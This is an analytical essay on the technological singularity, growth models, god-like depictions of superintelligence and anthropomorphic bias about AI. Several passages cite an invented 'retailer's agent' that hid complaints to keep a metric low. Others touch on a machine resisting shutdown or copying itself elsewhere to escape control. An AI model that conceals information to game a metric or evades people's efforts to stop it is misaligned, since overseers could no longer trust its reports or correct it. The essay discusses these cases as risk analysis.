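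Hanson complained, fairly, that Vinge seemed to mean just "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge's definition is so broad that it doesn't require the change to come from a single machine or happen on a single day. Those are guesses about how it might happen, and Vinge's own first guess was a distributed system.

### Kurzweil's date

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a much larger public with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to his "law of accelerating returns", people use each stage of a technology to create the next, so progress is exponential. Any one method improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, following an S-shaped curve. As it levels off, the pressure to find a replacement grows, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes that had stopped getting faster. Together, the successive S-curves look like one smooth rise. The rate of growth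 can also increase, because success attracts money to the chip industry and larger budgets speed up the next round of improvement.

Kurzweil used these curves to predict that by around 2020 a thousand dollars would buy as much computing power as one human brain has, and that by 2029 computers would be able to pass for human in conversation. He set the singularity in 2045, when he expected a thousand dollars to buy a billion times more computing power than all the human brains of 2005 combined. He kept the 2029 and 2045 dates in a 2024 sequel. His forecast, the source of the most famous date for the singularity, also has humans merging with their machines. He expected people to add implants to their brains little by little, until the non-biological part of their intelligence was far larger than the rest.

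Kurzweil wrote of a "knee" in the curve, where growth that has looked almost flat turns sharply upward. An exponential curve has no such point. Where it appears to bend depends on the chart's height and how many years it covers, so every generation can draw a chart on which the knee is about to come. Kurzweil accepts that his singularity only looks infinite from a limited perspective.

### What growth has to do to become infinite

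A mathematical singularity, as SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains, is a point where an equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results. Exponential growth never reaches one. Let x be some measure of technology that equals 1 at the start, and let k be 0.1 a year. If x grows in proportion to itself, then

dx/dt = kx, which gives x = e^(0.1t).

But x might help its own growth more strongly than that, as it would if better machines also made the research on machines more productive. If growth is proportional to the square of x, then

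dx/dt = kx², which gives x = 1/(1 − 0.1t).

| Years from the start | x when dx/dt = kx | x when dx/dt = kx² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.72 | No finite value |

In the squared case, 1/x falls by 0.1 every year. It starts at 1, so it reaches zero after ten years, when x has no finite value. Exponential growth doubles x every 6.9 years forever. Under the squared equation, the first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a decade.

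*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes an argument of the second kind from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI. In it, computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and machines as capable as humans take over the research. Their speed doubles after two years, so they do the next two years' work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. All the intervals add up to four years. The argument assumes that the same amount of work always produces another doubling, and that the work consists only of thinking, though even very fast machines would have to wait for chip factories to be built.

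A forecast date also depends heavily on how strongly x feeds back on itself. If growth is proportional to x to the power 1.5, the singularity comes in year 20 instead of year 10. With a power of 1.1 it comes in year 100, and with a power of 1 it never comes. Yet after five years, x is 1.67 with a power of 1.1 and 1.65 with a power of 1. Real data are always noisy, so a forecaster could hardly tell these two cases apart.

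Real processes never reach infinity. They run short of something first, such as energy, materials, money or customers, or circumstances change and the equation stops describing them. World population grew for a time at a rate proportional to its square, but growth slowed when people began to have smaller families.

However, growth that levels off can still be sudden. Suppose that x follows the squared equation but slows down as it nears a ceiling, because growth is multiplied by one minus the fraction of the ceiling already reached. With a ceiling of 1,000, x still rises from 100 to 990 in about two months, around the end of year 10. With a ceiling of 5, the change is gradual, and x takes nearly nine years to reach 2.5 and about fifteen to reach 4.5. Critics of the singularity often point out that nothing grows for ever. This rules out infinite growth, but to rule out a sudden change they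 would have to show that the ceiling is low.

Hutter takes a similar view. He defines a singularity strictly, as infinite change in an observable quantity within a finite time, and thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent one. But he also thinks today's computers are so far from the physical limits that progress up to those limits would still transform the world. He cites Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. If superhuman machines caused another such jump, the economy might double every month or even every week, but this growth would still be exponential and would not become infinite in a finite time.

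In theory, the singularity of a black hole is the point at its centre where density becomes infinite. The event horizon, some distance out, is the boundary from behind which nothing can return, not even light. Vinge's 1983 comparison mentions the centre, but it relies on a property of the horizon, which is that nobody can see past it. It is easy to confuse the two, and someone who does may expect an infinite quantity, a point of no return and a hidden future all at once, although each could occur without the others.

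### Three schools with conflicting claims

Yudkowsky was tired of hearing these ideas mixed up, so in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had co-founded, he sorted them into three schools. Each has a modest core claim and a bolder, strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
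| Event horizon | Minds smarter than humans will make the future stranger than most science fiction | The future after that is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting a smarter mind takes an equally smart one | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still, which closes a loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, and intelligence surges until it hits physical limits | Good and Yudkowsky himself |

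The core claims support each other, but the strong claims conflict. Extending today's trend in computing past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 means predicting a world that, according to the strong event-horizon claim, nobody can predict. It also assumes that the trend stays smooth, when an intelligence explosion would make progress far faster than the trend implies. The strong intelligence-explosion claim is also in tension with the strong event-horizon claim, since "it will race to the limits of physics" is a fairly definite prediction about a supposedly unpredictable future.

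The strong event-horizon claim looks the least convincing. Yudkowsky illustrates it by saying that you could predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, only if you played as well as it did. But a weak player could have confidently predicted that Deep Blue would beat him. In a discussion with colleagues, Hal Finney made a similar point about insects. A butterfly understands nothing of human life, but by flying away from large animals it avoids many of the people who would like to catch it. People might likewise predict some broad features of a superintelligence's behavior without being able to follow its reasoning.

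### How four routes became one machine

Amnon Eden concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), a report for policymakers, that all careful accounts of the singularity combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He had helped to edit a collection of essays by supporters and critics. The accounts differ on what accelerates, which might be intelligence, computing power per dollar or economic output, and on whether the discontinuity might last a few hours or several decades. The physicist Eric Chaisson, who contributed to the collection, accepts acceleration and even superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity. He argues that, on a cosmic scale, there is no reason to think this step more important than earlier ones.

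Eden found that the word "singularity" covered two very different futures. In one, machines become superintelligent and may threaten human existence, and in the other, humans enhance themselves and escape disease, ageing and hunger. People who argue about "the singularity" without saying which they mean can easily misunderstand each other, for example when one hopes to live for centuries and the other fears that everyone will die.

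Eden thinks films made the confusion worse. *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* linked the word to an army of hostile machines, and critics then attacked film plots as if they were researchers' hypotheses. He writes that nearly all serious accounts reject the robot uprising and describe the danger as machines that are indifferent to people rather than malevolent. The retailer's agent, which hid complaints to keep a number low, was indifferent in this sense. Eden cites two press articles that blamed researchers for film plots, which shows that the mistake occurs but not how common it is. He was also defending a debate he had taken part in for years, so he had some motive to think its critics had misunderstood it.

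His own report, however, describes Vinge's view more narrowly. It says that Good and Vinge both expected the singularity to take the form of ultraintelligent machines designing ever more intelligent machines, which is accurate for Good but leaves out three of Vinge's four routes. The definition in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction similarly singles out the point at which AGI outpaces human intelligence, though it also includes "the transition to posthumanity". In one of the dictionary's examples, from a 1989 story, a character describes technology changing too fast for people to keep up, without mentioning machine minds. By contrast, a 2011 *New Yorker* article describes the singularity as "the 'Matrix' moment", when artificial intelligence grows at least as strong as humankind.

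These quotations are too few to measure a trend, but they show the machine route replacing the others in some prominent places. This is plausibly because Good's argument is short and memorable, and refers to "the first ultraintelligent machine" in the singular. It is also plausibly because a network that slowly becomes more capable along with its users has no first moment and no obvious main character, which makes it awkward for journalists and screenwriters to write about.

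### Do the arguments need a singularity?

Someone who accepts Good's reasoning and then calls the result "the singularity" is likely to add three expectations: that it has a date, that it will be sudden, and that nobody can know what comes after it. This is an inference from what the word suggests, since none of these writers tested what listeners take from it.

The date is the easiest of these expectations to drop. Good's guess of 1978 was wrong, Vinge's period runs until 2030, and Kurzweil's prediction of 2045 depends on the cost of computing. Even if all three were wrong, the six-step argument would be no stronger or weaker. A single date also implies that only one threshold matters. A system might surpass people at writing software years before it could run a laboratory, and some dangers require neither ability. The retailer's agent did its damage with access to a mail filter and a web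 form, so a company that postponed its safety checks until the singularity would have missed that damage.

Good's argument requires progress to be fast compared with what came before, but not to happen overnight. The philosopher Max More objected in 1998 that even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". This seems right about work that involves building things or persuading people, but less certain about work done entirely in software, which can be copied in seconds. The word "singularity" already implies a sudden break, which makes it harder to debate the speed of change using evidence.

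The word "singularity" harms planning most by leading people to expect an unknowable future. In an interview that Elon University quotes, Vinge said he chose the word because things would be "completely unknowable" after people had made machines smarter than themselves. Taken literally, this would mean that no decision made beforehand could be better than any other, since nobody could say what difference it would make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out this consequence in 1998 and thought the idea created "a mental block". He argued that whoever builds a superintelligence may be able to influence what it values, and that we could predict a good deal about what it would do from its values. Vinge himself did not take the claim literally. He hoped people could still set the initial conditions, and he went on writing novels about minds greater than ours.

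The word does have some use as a warning, because people tend to expect the next twenty years to bring about as much change as the last twenty, and this may be a mistake. The term "intelligence explosion" serves as the same warning and also names the mechanism, so critics can ask whether the returns to each improvement are large enough to sustain the explosion.

### The word in 2025 and 2026

Some of the people most concerned with the subject have dropped the term. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute held an annual Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012. In 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but it continued to work on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Singularity University, which Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announced in 2009, kept the word and applied it to fast-moving technologies in general.

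Leaders of AI companies have since revived the word, often in a milder sense. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that he was "near the singularity; unclear which side". In his June essay "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that humanity was past the event horizon and that the takeoff had begun. In July 2026 he said that "we are now in the singularity", but described it as part of "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point.

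In the mathematical sense this is a contradiction, because exponential growth has no singularity. The black-hole comparison fits Altman's account better. According to general relativity, a traveller who fell through the horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing special as she crossed it, even though she could never go back. Altman's gentle version has a precedent in Vinge, who allowed for a gentle takeoff in 1998, but it lacks the sudden break that most people would take the word "singularity" to mean.

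Other business leaders give different dates. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, said the world entered the singularity on January 1, 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that it had begun that year, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said humanity is only in its "foothills". They could all see roughly the same AI systems, so they probably disagree more about what would count as a singularity than about the technology. Altman, Clark and Hassabis also lead companies that sell AI, and those companies may benefit if customers believe they are living through a turning point in history.

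## Why is superintelligence described as a god, and what follows from the comparison?

People who compare superintelligence to a god mostly mean that it would be far more powerful than humans, who could neither follow its reasoning nor control it. Worried investors, engineers who hope for guidance, and critics who find the whole subject absurd all use the comparison, so the word "god" alone is weak evidence of what a speaker expects.

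### Who uses the language, and why

Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, used the comparison as a warning in a 2023 essay for the *Financial Times*. He thought "AGI" could not convey how much such a machine would change, so he called it "God-like AI". According to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he feared a force "beyond our control or understanding", and asked companies to spend more on safety research, cooperate instead of racing and accept some government oversight. His definition was less grand than the label, since it required nothing infinite, only a computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world around it.

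Anthony Levandowski, who worked on Google's self-driving cars, treated the comparison as a reason to worship AI. Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) reports that in 2015 he set up a church, Way of the Future, for "the realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". In a 2017 interview quoted by Big Think, he said that AI "will effectively be a god", though not the kind that makes lightning. The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* describes the church's political aim as a peaceful transfer of power from humans to machines. The church dissolved at the end of 2020, and Levandowski announced its return in 2023. CathNews' *Former Google engineer's AI church* (2023) quotes him as saying that engineers were now making things that "see everything, be everywhere, know everything". Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) cites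 a report that the revived church had a "couple thousand" followers, a figure that is hard to check.

Some people already treat chatbots as oracles. In May 2025 *Rolling Stone* reported on users who believed that ChatGPT was revealing cosmic truths to them or had chosen them for a divine mission. Much of the evidence came from worried partners and relatives, so we can't tell from it how often this happens. An oracle is a more modest kind of god than Hogarth's, because it only has to know hidden things and doesn't need any power of its own.

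The Catholic Church objects to any such worship. In *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI from January 2025, the Vatican warned that putting something humans made in God's place is idolatry, and that AI may tempt people more than older idols did because it seems to speak. Other believers see less conflict. Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, writes that the singularity is not a religion but is compatible with religious views. Giulio Prisco, a founder of a small movement called the Turing Church, wants people to use advanced technology to build gods, become gods and resurrect the dead.

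Critics often use religious language to mock belief in the singularity. The phrase "rapture of the nerds" compares it to the moment when some evangelical Christians believe Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven. In *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, Doctorow wrote that he could not tell whether the singularity was a technical belief system or a spiritual one, and he later co-wrote a comic novel called *The Rapture of the Nerds*. The theologian William Grassie, quoted by CTNS, calls the movement "a kind of secular religion". In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) applies the same criticism to people who expect disaster, and describes their superintelligence as "a quasi-magical entity". In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein remembers a milder joke from about 2002 by the atheist rabbi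 Sherwin Wine, who had always said there was no God but "never said there wouldn't be one in the future".

### Blessed by the algorithm

People also talk this way about much simpler software. Singler (2020), in *Blessed by the algorithm*, searched Twitter for that phrase, found 181 tweets from September 2014 to October 2019, and sorted them by hand into seven types. The largest group, 54 tweets, did not say what the blessing was. Another 33 were about luck in gig work, and 31 were about the success or failure of something the user had posted. Only 26 had explicitly religious elements, such as altars or praying hands, and 11 of those also belonged to another type. The busiest month came after a Twitter executive quoted a Lyft driver who said he was having a great day because the algorithm had blessed him.

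The "algorithm" in these tweets recommends videos or assigns passengers to drivers, which does not require superintelligence. But it affects people's incomes and they cannot inspect it, and Singler thinks this may add to their sense that it has a will. Users suggested winning its favour through money, virtue or prayer, as worshippers do with gods. A machine can therefore seem god-like without being very capable, so describing a system this way is poor evidence of what it can do.

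Many of the tweets were jokes, but Singler takes them seriously because parody can help a new movement form. She accepts that the phrase was rare and does not claim it was changing how people describe their lives. Several users wrote of algorithm "gods" in the plural, presumably because they knew each platform has its own system.

Singler also published a case study in 2020 of pictures that rework Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* with a human hand and a machine hand. In the fresco, God is about to give life to Adam, so the new version can show either humans creating the machine or people waiting for the machine to give them life.

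### The pattern of an apocalypse

In ancient Jewish and Christian writing, an apocalypse is good news for the faithful because God destroys a corrupt world in order to replace it. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, found the same structure in popular books about robots. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three shared elements: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. Its examples come mainly from the roboticist Hans Moravec and from Kurzweil.

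| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| **What is wrong now** | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies make people forgetful, slow to learn and mortal |
| **What comes next** | A kingdom that God cleanses of evil | A virtual world of vastly intelligent machines |
| **How people enter it** | In glorified, angelic bodies | As software, after a computer copies their minds |
| **Why it is certain** | God has planned it | Evolution and technology lead there |

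In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) adds that these authors nearly all reject the Jewish and Christian God but adopt the promise of salvation and gain cultural authority from it. Their audience knew this promise. Cole-Turner (2012), who compares Kurzweil with the evangelical writer Hal Lindsey, cites a Gallup report that 81 percent of Americans believed in heaven.

The parallels are close, but Geraci found them in a small group of books, and even there he notes exceptions. Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to add computers to their brains, not to leave their bodies behind. The pattern also fits the promise of immortality much better than the basic case for superintelligence. Good's six-step argument doesn't mention heaven or a purified body. Yudkowsky, who accepts much of that argument, has complained about "apocalyptism" in talk of the singularity.

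Geraci uses Japan to show that religion can lead people to picture machines differently. In Shinto, manufactured objects can be sacred, as trees and rocks can. In 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton that resembled a Buddhist sculpture, and when Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. In that tradition a machine can be sacred without being supreme, so nobody has to fear or obey it.

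### What would a superintelligence need to be?

Randall Reed, whose work Singler discusses, says the god in these comparisons has three attributes: it can do everything, knows everything and is everywhere. Popular accounts often add that it is a single being, that its arrival is inevitable and that nobody can understand it. The usual arguments for taking superintelligence seriously require only a system that is far better than people at tasks such as research, planning and persuasion, and that has some way to act on the results.

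Some writers on AI have rejected the comparison to a god. In 2002 Mitchell Howe answered questions about "the Sysop", a hypothetical AI that would act as a systems operator for the world. He wrote that it would not expect worship, could not take credit for creating the universe, would take orders from mortals and might never exist.

A superintelligence could not know everything, because some problems have too many possible solutions for any computer to check. A plan of 300 yes-or-no decisions has 2^300 possible versions, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the same time, a computer a million times faster could check every version of a plan with only about 20 more decisions, since 2^20 is roughly a million. For many such problems, nobody knows a shortcut that always works, though nobody has proved that none exists. This rules out guaranteed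 perfection, but a machine could still be far better than people. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player even though they cannot search the whole game.

Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow quickly, also limit knowledge. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measurements a thousand times more exact would then extend the useful forecast by about twenty days, and measurements a million times more exact by about forty. The gain would be smaller in real weather, because errors in its smallest features grow even faster. No amount of intelligence would produce a reliable list of next year's storms. However, a machine could protect its servers from rain without predicting storms, by keeping them under a good roof.

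A machine also wouldn't need unlimited power to be dangerous. It would only need enough to overcome whatever people did to stop it, which in the case of the retailer's agent was very little. Even a very fast thinker would be slowed by the time experiments take. A drug trial that measures survival after five years lasts at least five years. If waiting takes up 40 percent of a research project and thinking takes up the rest, infinitely fast thinking makes the project only two and a half times as fast. If waiting takes up 5 percent, the project becomes twenty times as fast. The limit therefore matters most in fields like medicine, and much less in mathematics or computer hacking. A superintelligence could also reduce the waiting by choosing better experiments, running many at once or simulating some of them.

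Energy limits machine intelligence less than it seems to. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a data centre that uses a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, draws as much power as 50 million brains. Computers could also become far more efficient before they reached any known physical limit. The need for energy matters more because it makes a machine easier to control. Unlike a god, a machine that needs a power station has a physical location, an electricity bill and suppliers who can cut it off, at least until it copies itself elsewhere.

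The arguments don't depend on a single mind either, since several competing systems might be as dangerous as one. A system spread over a planet couldn't be perfectly unified anyway. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, and a three-gigahertz processor goes through 200 million cycles in that time, so distant parts of the system would always be working with slightly different information, though they could still pursue the same goal.

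Of the god-like attributes, inevitability most discourages people from acting. Hogarth's appeal to slow down assumes that people can still affect when and how advanced AI arrives. Expert arguments usually claim only that its arrival is likely. The review *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013) singles out a chapter in which Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel argue that no obstacle is likely to prevent a rapid intelligence explosion. A new obstacle could prove them wrong, but people who think the outcome is fixed have no reason to look for one.

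In *The Slowdown Hypothesis*, Plebe and Perconti (2012) expect progress towards human-level AI to slow. In their model, research on each mental ability gradually approaches its goal but also reveals new abilities to work on, one every five or eight years. As a result, the remaining distance hardly shrinks in a simulated century. They chose those intervals themselves, so the simulation illustrates their assumption but doesn't confirm it. They also wrote that no artificial system had ever designed a new algorithm, but Google DeepMind has since built several that do, including AlphaEvolve in 2025.

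When people say that a superintelligence would be beyond understanding, they may mean that nobody could explain how it works, predict what it will do or tell whether its answers are right. The theologian Noreen Herzfeld compares AI to the enchanted broom in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which does what it was told and causes a flood because the apprentice doesn't understand the spell. But people can often check an answer they could not have found. It may be impossible in practice to find the two prime factors of a 600-digit number, yet a laptop can multiply them in a fraction of a second to confirm them. Nobody can check a thirty-year economic plan this way, so a machine that people didn't understand would be most dangerous when they had to take its advice on trust.

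Reed also asks whether the machine would be good, as believers usually assume their god is. Levandowski hoped that AI would help and guide people. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt this, since it holds that intelligence and goodness can occur in almost any combination. Anyone who trusts a superintelligence because it is wise is relying on the religious image and needs a separate argument for that trust.

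### Science or faith?

In *Software Immortals*, Proudfoot (2012) asks whether believers in the singularity have enough evidence. She examines the promise that people will live for ever as software, which she calls "techno-supernaturalism". The physicist Frank Tipler, for example, expects future machines to resurrect the dead as simulations. He thinks they will feel obliged to do so because honouring one's father and mother is a universal moral principle. This in effect assumes that a superhuman mind would have a human conscience. Proudfoot replies that the machines may feel no more obligation to us than we feel to millipedes.

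She also compares Bostrom's promise of bliss beyond human imagination with the teaching of Maimonides, a twelfth-century rabbi who said that nobody on earth could comprehend the bliss of the world to come. If only the blessed can understand the promise, everyone else learns almost nothing from it. Her criticism is persuasive, but it applies to the hope of immortality and not to most warnings about superintelligence. She herself quotes Moravec's remark that "superintelligence is not perfection".

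*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello, 2012) criticizes the main argument for the Singularity, using the philosopher David Chalmers's version of Good's reasoning. This version has three premises: people will create AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI will create one more intelligent than people, and the more intelligent AI will create superintelligence.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, and the paper then assesses how strong each one is. A rationalist may believe the conclusion if every premise is at least probable, while an empiricist needs direct observation. Anyone who believes without meeting either standard is a fideist, a person who relies on faith. The paper puts believers in the singularity in this group on the grounds that the premises are not even probable. It argued that a toddler could outdo any machine at conversation,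 and that no machine could write a program from the mathematical description of a simple function. It also objected that nobody had explained how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence, other than in speed.

Vinge replied that the programming task sounded feasible with the software of the time. He also suggested a first standard for superhuman intelligence, a machine that could pass for human in conversation and ran much faster than a person. He has turned out to be right about programming, and language models now hold conversations that no toddler could, so most of the evidence offered against the first premise no longer holds. The second and third premises are still open, because further improvement might prove too hard even for a machine that matches people.

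Their standard also has the odd consequence that a rationalist may believe a conclusion even when its premises are probably not all true. If each of the three premises has a 60 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, every premise is probable, but the chance that all three are true is only about 22 percent. Someone who puts the chance of superintelligence at 22 percent and wants precautions needs no faith, just as people need none to insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen.

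### Does the resemblance make the idea false?

Critics sometimes treat an idea's resemblance to religion as enough reason to dismiss it. Their one reasonable argument is that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, as Thelot points out with a list of failed dates. That record is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year, but a weaker reason to dismiss a danger for which somebody has described a mechanism. Many prophets had wrongly predicted fire from the sky before nuclear weapons made it possible to destroy cities within minutes.

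An idea can resemble religion and still be correct. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom", and some scientists disliked the theory partly because it sounded like the biblical creation. Later observations supported its central claim. Both Proudfoot and Bringsjord et al. accept that their criticisms do not show that the idea of a singularity is false. Singler objects to Reed's suggestion that a superintelligence might really have god-like power, arguing that such scenarios are products of an apocalyptic culture. That may explain where the scenarios came from, but it doesn't show whether they could happen.

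The critics' better argument is that the resemblance explains why some people are more confident than the evidence allows. Proudfoot draws on terror management theory, according to which people who fear death find comfort in believing in immortality and in powerful beings who protect them. At the end of *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, Hogarth recalls how his family hoped for a new treatment for his sister, a doctor who died of a brain tumour in 2015, and writes that he understands why people want to believe.

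If hope can persuade people without good arguments, their conviction is weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose a thoughtful person would accept the case for superintelligence 90 percent of the time if it were sound and 30 percent of the time if it were not. An outsider who starts out 50 percent confident that the case is sound should become 75 percent confident on learning that she accepts it. If hope raised her chance of accepting an unsound case to 80 percent, the outsider should become only 53 percent confident. Hope's influence on believers does not change how strong their arguments are.

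The theory explains the hopeful version better than the fearful one, since few people find it comforting to expect that a machine will kill them. It has also failed one test. If forecasters were hoping to be rescued from death, they should tend to predict human-level AI just before the end of their own lives. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in predictions that gave dates and did not find it. Wishes might still distort forecasts in ways Armstrong and Sotala didn't test.

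Sceptics can have religious motives too. The conviction that no machine could ever match a person comes partly from the belief that each human has an immaterial soul, but that is no better a reason to reject it than religious motives are to reject belief in superintelligence.

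## How does picturing AI as a person affect reasoning about its risks?

People usually predict what someone will do by imagining themselves in that person's place. This works well because human beings are so alike. When people use the same method on a machine, they may assume, without noticing, that it feels anger or pride or wants to rule. Films supply vivid examples of such machines. The habit can make someone too afraid of AI or not afraid enough. It also confuses arguments between experts, who often accuse each other of it.

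### Putting yourself in the machine's place

In a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) calls the habit of picturing AI as a person anthropomorphic bias and traces it to evolution. Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another person, and people have more in common than they notice. Suppose an emotion depended on ten independent genes, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten. A gene that helps only alongside the other nine gives almost no advantage until they are common, so complex machinery either spreads to nearly everyone or doesn't evolve. Because people share this machinery, one person's feelings are a fair guide to another's.

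Expectations based on people are a poor guide to a machine with a different origin. Yudkowsky writes that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

Knowing this may not be enough to prevent the mistake. In a 1996 experiment that Yudkowsky describes, Justin Barrett and Frank Keil gave people stories about God, such as one in which God saves someone from drowning. These people firmly believed that God could be in several places and attend to several things at once. But when they retold the stories or answered questions about them, they tended to describe a God who was in one place and did one thing after another. Another group read the same stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors "cover every square centimeter of the earth", and made the same mistake, though significantly less often. Retelling any story encourages people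 to put events in order, which may explain part of the result but would not explain why people made the mistake more often with God than with the computer.

People can also defend a humanlike prediction with reasons that themselves assume a humanlike mind. Covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a giant insect from space carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky imagines asking the artist why an insect would find her attractive. The artist replies that advanced aliens could alter themselves to prefer soft skin. But an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change, even if it could make it.

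Arguments about AI can go wrong by assuming it has human motives. Someone might accept that machines have no built-in resentment, but argue that a clever one would take revenge once it realised it was working without pay. That realisation would lead to revenge only in a mind that already cared about fairness. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, although it would support their own conclusion that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

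Picturing AI as a person can also be falsely reassuring. A person who is polite and helpful for months has usually earned some trust, because faking good will is tiring and makes most people feel guilty. A program might produce polite sentences without effort or guilt. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky was more worried about false reassurance than about needless fear, since builders who wrongly believed their AI was friendly would switch it on.

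### How a story comes to count as evidence

Films add a second problem by showing some futures and leaving out others. Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that if films and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we probably overrate the futures that make good stories. He called this "good-story bias". A film in which heroes fight off robot warriors is fun to watch, while one in which humanity dies out without warning would hardly sell. The second future might be much more probable and still feel far-fetched. Bostrom's remedy is to give more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones.

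He did not measure the bias, and he called the psychology of risk a messy field. His remedy doesn't specify how large the correction should be. A scenario's dullness isn't evidence that it is likely, and many dull scenarios are extremely improbable. But the remedy would help with a case like the retailer's agent, whose mail filter and faulty web form are so tedious that a safety committee might never think of them.

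Fictional evidence is a scene from a story that someone treats as if it were an observed case. Yudkowsky named this mistake in a 2007 essay on the website Read the Sequences, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. People use *The Terminator* as a historian might use a war in another country, asking whether the same thing will happen here, even though hardly anyone thinks the film is a documentary. "The movie is not believed, but it is available," he writes. When journalists hear about connecting brains to computers, for instance, they may ask whether the future will contain the Borg, the cold half-machine people of *Star Trek*. They may not ask how anyone knows that such a connection would make people less kind, because they have already taken that assumption from the series.

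Someone once argued that Vinge didn't expect brain-computer links to add much intelligence, because the character with the most advanced technology in one of his novels wasn't very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was treating a fictional man as real. The novel was at most weak evidence of what Vinge believed, since Vinge may have weakened the character to help the plot.

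Invented stories, including the one about the retailer's agent, still have a place in the discussion. A story can explain a mechanism or show that several assumptions fit together, and philosophers and physicists use imaginary cases for both purposes. The fallacy is using a story to judge how likely its outcome is, because a storyteller has to choose one outcome even when unsure what would happen.

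People who start from a film also adopt its question about AI before examining it. Yudkowsky illustrates this by treating the plot of *The Matrix* as one possibility among 2^100 and measuring evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds in the plot's favour. After 98 bits, the odds are still 4 to 1 against the plot. After eight more, they are 64 to 1 in its favour. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to justify considering the plot, and someone who starts by asking "will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that step.

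The essay is less convincing about how strongly films affect us. It relies partly on experiments in which glimpsing a single word changed people's judgements, and psychologists have since failed to repeat many of the more striking results of that kind.

### Two sums

Suppose a film has five steps. An army gives a computer control of its missiles, the computer becomes much more capable than its builders expected, they try to switch it off, it launches the missiles, and its robots hunt down the survivors. Give each step an 80 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened, which is absurdly generous. The chance of the whole story is then

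0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33, or about 33 percent.

Each step added to a story lowers its probability, but can make it feel more likely. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes several experiments on this error, called the conjunction fallacy. In the most famous one, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told 88 students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. 89 percent of the students thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

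A version with dice and real money avoids the ambiguity of the original question, in which students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. The die had four green faces and two red ones, and students won $25 if the sequence they chose came up during 20 rolls. Of the 125 students, 65 percent chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can never come up more often, but it has a larger share of green and looks more typical of the die.

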